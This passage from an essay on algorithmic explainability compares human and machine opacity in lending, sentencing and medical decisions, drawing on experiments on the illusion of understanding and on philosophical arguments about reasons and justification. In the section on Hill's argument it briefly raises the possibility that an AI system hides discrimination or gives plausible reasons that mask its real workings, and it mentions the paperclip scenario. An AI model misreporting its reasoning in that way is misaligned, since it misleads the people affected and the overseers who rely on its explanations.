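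Zerilli and colleagues also propose that an algorithm's decisions be explained as people justify their own actions, by citing beliefs and aims. The philosopher Daniel Dennett calls this the intentional stance: we predict someone's behaviour by treating her as someone who acts rationally on beliefs and desires, without knowing anything about her brain. A lender could tell an applicant that its model took her missed payments as a sign that she would default, and would not have to describe the network's "architectural innards". In later work that Peters quotes, Zerilli adds that the explanations must let people predict the system's outputs much better than chance, and at least as well as people's own explanations let others predict what they do.

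Such explanations are of little use when something has gone wrong inside the machine. Suppose a lender's database enters "99 years" whenever an applicant leaves the length of employment blank, and the model approves a man with no job. Saying that the model believed he had a very secure job would do little to help a technician, who needs to know about the 99 to fix the fault. We also look for the mechanism when something goes wrong in people, so asking for it here is not a double standard. If a loan officer's judgment suddenly deteriorates because of a brain tumour, a scan will help her doctor more than her reasons will.

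The second premise has a different weakness. People may accept an officer's one-sentence explanation only because she has nothing better to offer. A bank can easily print its scorecard, so applicants could reasonably complain if it gave them only a sentence as vague as hers. This objection is much weaker for a large neural network, because its owner has no such table to print. There are also limits on what anyone may demand of an officer because, unlike a program, she has some right to keep her thoughts private.

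### How well people think they understand

Zerilli and colleagues suspect that people ask so much of algorithms because they overestimate how transparent other people are. In *The Human Black-Box*, Bonezzi, Ostinelli and Melzner (2022) tested a version of this idea in three experiments, each with about 400 people recruited through Amazon Mechanical Turk, an online marketplace for small paid tasks. Each participant read about a decision made by either a person or an algorithm, then rated how well they understood the decision-making process, from 1 (not at all) to 7 (completely).

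Half of the participants gave this rating straight away. The others first had to explain the process in detail, writing "GAP" wherever they did not know something. Earlier research had used this task to show that people overestimate how well they understand mechanical devices. The table shows the average ratings:

| Decision | Person | Algorithm | Person, after trying to explain | Algorithm, after trying to explain |
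|---|---|---|---|---|
| A judge or algorithm assesses the risk of reoffending | 5.35 | 3.96 | 3.22 | 3.03 |
| A recruiter or algorithm assesses video interviews | 5.92 | 4.15 | 3.74 | 2.94 |
| A radiologist or algorithm reads MRI scans | 4.69 | 3.17 | 2.94 | 2.61 |

At first, people felt they understood the human much better than the machine, by 1.4 to 1.8 points. Trying to explain lowered the ratings for both, but more for the human, and most of the gap disappeared. For recruiters, a gap of 0.8 points remained.

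Bonezzi and colleagues think the illusion arises partly because people assume that others decide as they would themselves. In one experiment, they told some participants that ordinary people find it easy to judge whether a defendant will reoffend, and told others that it is very hard. Those told it was easy rated their understanding of a judge at 4.64, compared with 3.76 for the others. The two groups gave nearly the same ratings for an algorithm (3.96 and 3.99). In another experiment, people who first wrote about how they differed from a radiologist rated their understanding of one at 3.25, compared with 4.17 for those who had not. The same exercise did not significantly change the ratings for an algorithm.

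Cadario, Longoni and Morewedge, in *Understanding, explaining, and utilizing medical artificial intelligence*, found a similar illusion about human medical decisions in experiments with 2,699 people. Ostinelli, Bonezzi and Lisjak, in *Unintended effects of algorithmic transparency*, report that merely believing an explanation is available makes people feel that they understand an algorithm, even if they never read the explanation. A legal right to an explanation might therefore reassure many people who never use it.

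These results suggest why people worry less about human opacity, but they do not show that people and algorithms are equally opaque. Nobody compared the participants' explanations with how judges or algorithms decide. Someone who cannot write down a judge's reasoning step by step may still predict quite well which defendants will worry the judge. In Morris and colleagues' experiments, strangers who read 100 of a person's choices of home estimated that person's weights fairly well. Bonezzi and colleagues also studied only situations in which people had no information about how the decision-maker worked.

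The experiments also cannot settle which standard is right. If people accept too little explanation from judges because they wrongly think they understand how judges decide, the remedy could be to ask judges to explain more. The participants seem to have wanted that. *Supplemental Materials for The Human Black-Box* reports three more experiments, with about 200 people each, on whether a decision-maker should have to explain what information it used and exactly how it weighted it. On a scale from 1 to 7, demand for explanation averaged between 5.66 and 5.79 for algorithms and between 4.73 and 5.43 for people. Demand was higher for algorithms, but the demand for explanations from human experts casts doubt on the premise that we are content with what experts can offer.

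Bonezzi and colleagues suggest that society may lose out if it holds algorithms to a higher standard than less accurate people. Young (2022) replies, in the British Psychological Society article *Decisions made by human experts can be as inscrutable as those made by algorithms*, that this depends on whether the algorithms are more accurate, and that clear evidence that they are would do more to persuade sceptics.

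### Human opacity and machine opacity

In *Against the Double Standard Argument in AI Ethics*, Hill does not dispute that a machine can be as transparent as a person, but he denies that this makes it transparent enough. In his view, we can accept hidden processes in human minds because they are much the same from one person to the next, change slowly and are fairly safe. AI systems, he argues, learn from very different data, pursue different goals and change quickly.

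Hill's most extreme example comes from the philosopher Nick Bostrom, who worries that an AI might turn the whole universe into paper clips to fulfill its instructions. No human manager, however opaque, would do this. A more ordinary worry is that an algorithm might find new ways to discriminate and to hide it, whereas human prejudices are familiar. The pneumonia records show how strange a learned pattern can be, since no doctor would have concluded that asthma protects patients.

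Hill argues that this is not a double standard, because he would ask just as much of people if new kinds of people appeared who were as varied and fast-changing as AI systems. But his argument does not apply to all algorithms. By his criteria of stability and uniformity, a published points table does better than a judge. The Public Safety Assessment, for example, gives the same record the same points in every court that uses it, whereas the Texan magistrates did not always decide similar cases alike.

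The argument also supports testing at least as much as it supports explanation. Hill fears that a system could give plausible reasons while its real workings ignore human welfare. Asking it for more reasons would not help unless someone could check them.

### Reasons that shape later decisions

Peters objects to the premise that people are as opaque as machines. He argues that when someone gives a reason for a decision, she also commits herself to acting on that reason in future. Suppose a recruiter says that she rejected an applicant for lack of experience, then hires somebody with none. Her colleagues will criticise her for being inconsistent, rather than simply conclude that experience matters to her only sometimes. Because she can expect this criticism, she has a motive to make her decisions fit her stated reasons.

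Some of Peters's evidence comes from experiments that others have cited against human self-knowledge. In studies of "choice blindness", people picked the more attractive of two faces, and the experimenter then secretly swapped the photographs. Most people did not notice and sincerely explained a choice they had not made. But when they later chose between the same faces again, they picked the one they had given reasons for, so reasons that were false about the first choice predicted the next one well. In a similar experiment on political opinions, people received false feedback about their own answers. Many accepted it, and the change in their opinions was still there a week later, especially among those who had given reasons.

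Explanation software such as LIME does not affect the model it explains. Peters imagines a program that predicts reoffending from ethnicity, in a population where ethnicity and age are correlated. If the explanation software wrongly attributes a prediction to age, it will keep making the same mistake in later cases until a programmer notices. A person who gave age as her reason, however, would tend to rely on age afterwards. Letting the explanation software control the model would defeat the purpose of using a complicated model, because the simpler software would then make the decisions.

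Peters adds that an expert's hunches can have a rational origin. A doctor may have learned in training why a combination of symptoms is dangerous, forgotten the explanation and kept the habit. She can no longer explain her judgment, but it rests on reasons that other people once checked. He accepts that prejudices can become habits in the same way.

He claims only that people's explanations are sometimes more transparent than those of machines, and he knew of no study that had compared how well the two predict later decisions. The evidence about faces and political opinions may not carry over to professional work. Harries's doctors had spent years learning and repeating how one ought to prescribe, yet their stated weights still differed from their fitted ones. Social pressure also works only if somebody notices the inconsistency. A loan applicant refused for having too much debt usually never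 learns that the same officer approved someone with more.

The contrast is somewhat weaker for language models. When a model writes its reasons before its verdict, it generates the verdict from text that includes those reasons, so they can influence the verdict. They don't affect the next applicant's case unless the developer stores them or uses them in training. Weller and Barkett also found that models are unreliable at correcting their own weights.

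### What the person affected can ask for

One can also accept that people and machines are equally opaque and conclude that both should explain more. *AI, Opacity, and Personal Autonomy* (2022) argues that an opaque decision can threaten the autonomy of the people it affects, even if the decision-maker does its job excellently. A loan applicant who does not know why she was refused cannot tell whether to pay off a debt, wait a year or try another lender. She has this problem whether an officer or a program refused her, so the argument applies the same standard to both. On this argument, she can demand only the information that bears on her own plans, not a full account of how the system works.

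An applicant might also claim she is owed due consideration, meaning that whoever decides should take proper account of the facts of her case. If an officer refuses her without opening the file, she has a complaint even if a careful reading would have led to the same result. An explanation helps her check whether she received due consideration.

There is some reason to require more explanation from a lending program than from a loan officer. An applicant can tell an officer that she missed a payment because she was in hospital, and the officer can take that into account. The program's scorecard has no line for illness, and she can learn that hers was not considered only if the lender tells her which factors the card contains. A list of the factors is enough to show her this, even without the points assigned to each.

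### Justifying a decision instead of explaining it

All these arguments assume that it matters what produced a decision. Babic, Cohen and Savulescu (2026), in *Justifiability and AI*, think that the people affected mainly need a good argument that the decision is right. They distinguish motivating reasons, which move someone to act, from normative reasons, which count in favour of the act. For example, John suspects that he has a blood-borne disease, and he donates blood because the donation service will test it, which is less trouble than seeing his doctor. This motivating reason explains what he did, but it is not a good reason, because he is putting other patients at risk.

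Babic and colleagues argue that software like LIME and SHAP is supposed to provide motivating reasons but does not. Normative reasons are available even when nobody can see inside the model. Similarly, doctors prescribe paracetamol with confidence although nobody fully understands how it relieves pain. Understanding also does not guarantee trust. If a simple, public formula for allocating donated organs were fair except that it penalised people who drive red sports cars, people would trust it less the better they understood it.

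Suppose an algorithm ranks a patient called Tom 57th in a queue of 100 for kidneys. The first 50 places have gone to white patients in their fifties in poor health, and the other 50 to young, healthy black patients, including Tom. Even a complete account of the calculation would not tell him whether the ranking is acceptable. He needs an argument about medical need, the chance of a successful transplant, the years of life each patient would gain, and whether race played any part. Babic and colleagues doubt that software can or should make such arguments, because facts alone cannot determine which moral principles to adopt.

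This view fits some of the problems with decision weights. A law school may agree that only test scores and college grades should count, but not know how best to combine them. Babic and colleagues suggest leaving that to an algorithm. A rejected student would learn more from a defence of using only those two factors than from the exact weights. Dawes's results with random weights suggest that many other weights would have ranked the students in much the same order.

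### The right decision for a bad reason

Suppose a loan applicant has defaulted on three loans and lives in a poor district. The lender's model ignores her defaults and refuses her because of her address. The decision is easy to justify, because any sensible lender would have refused her over the defaults, but they played no part in the model's decision.

She has arguably lost nothing she was entitled to. The same model also refuses her neighbour, who has never missed a payment, and that refusal cannot be justified. Someone who checked every decision on its merits would therefore find the fault without looking inside the model.

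However, checking decisions one at a time can miss unfairness. Suppose that the lender requires 170 points from applicants in one district and 160 from those in another. It refuses someone with 165 points in the first district because "below 170 the risk is too high", and approves someone with 165 in the second because "above 160 the risk is acceptable". Both cut-offs are reasonable, so each decision can be justified. The unfairness appears only when someone compares the two cases or runs the model again with a different address, and an applicant who receives only her own letter cannot do either.

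Babic and colleagues compare their approach to that of an appeal court. The appeal judge examines the reasons in the trial judge's written opinion and does not ask about his private motives, such as sympathy for the police from his days as a prosecutor. But they accept that evidence the trial judge had taken a bribe would matter, however sound his opinion was.

This exception is hard to confine to bribes. A bribe matters because the judge would have ruled the same way even if the law had been against the ruling. The model that refuses people because of their address has the same defect, and it will keep refusing an applicant's neighbours whatever their records. Babic and colleagues also require a model to be reliable, which would exclude many such models. But the rule about asthma was accurate on the hospital's records and would have become dangerous only when the hospital acted on it. A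 justification can show an applicant that a lender was right to refuse her, but the lender still has to know what produced the refusal, or at least test how the model responds to changes in the file, to judge whether the next refusal is likely to be right.
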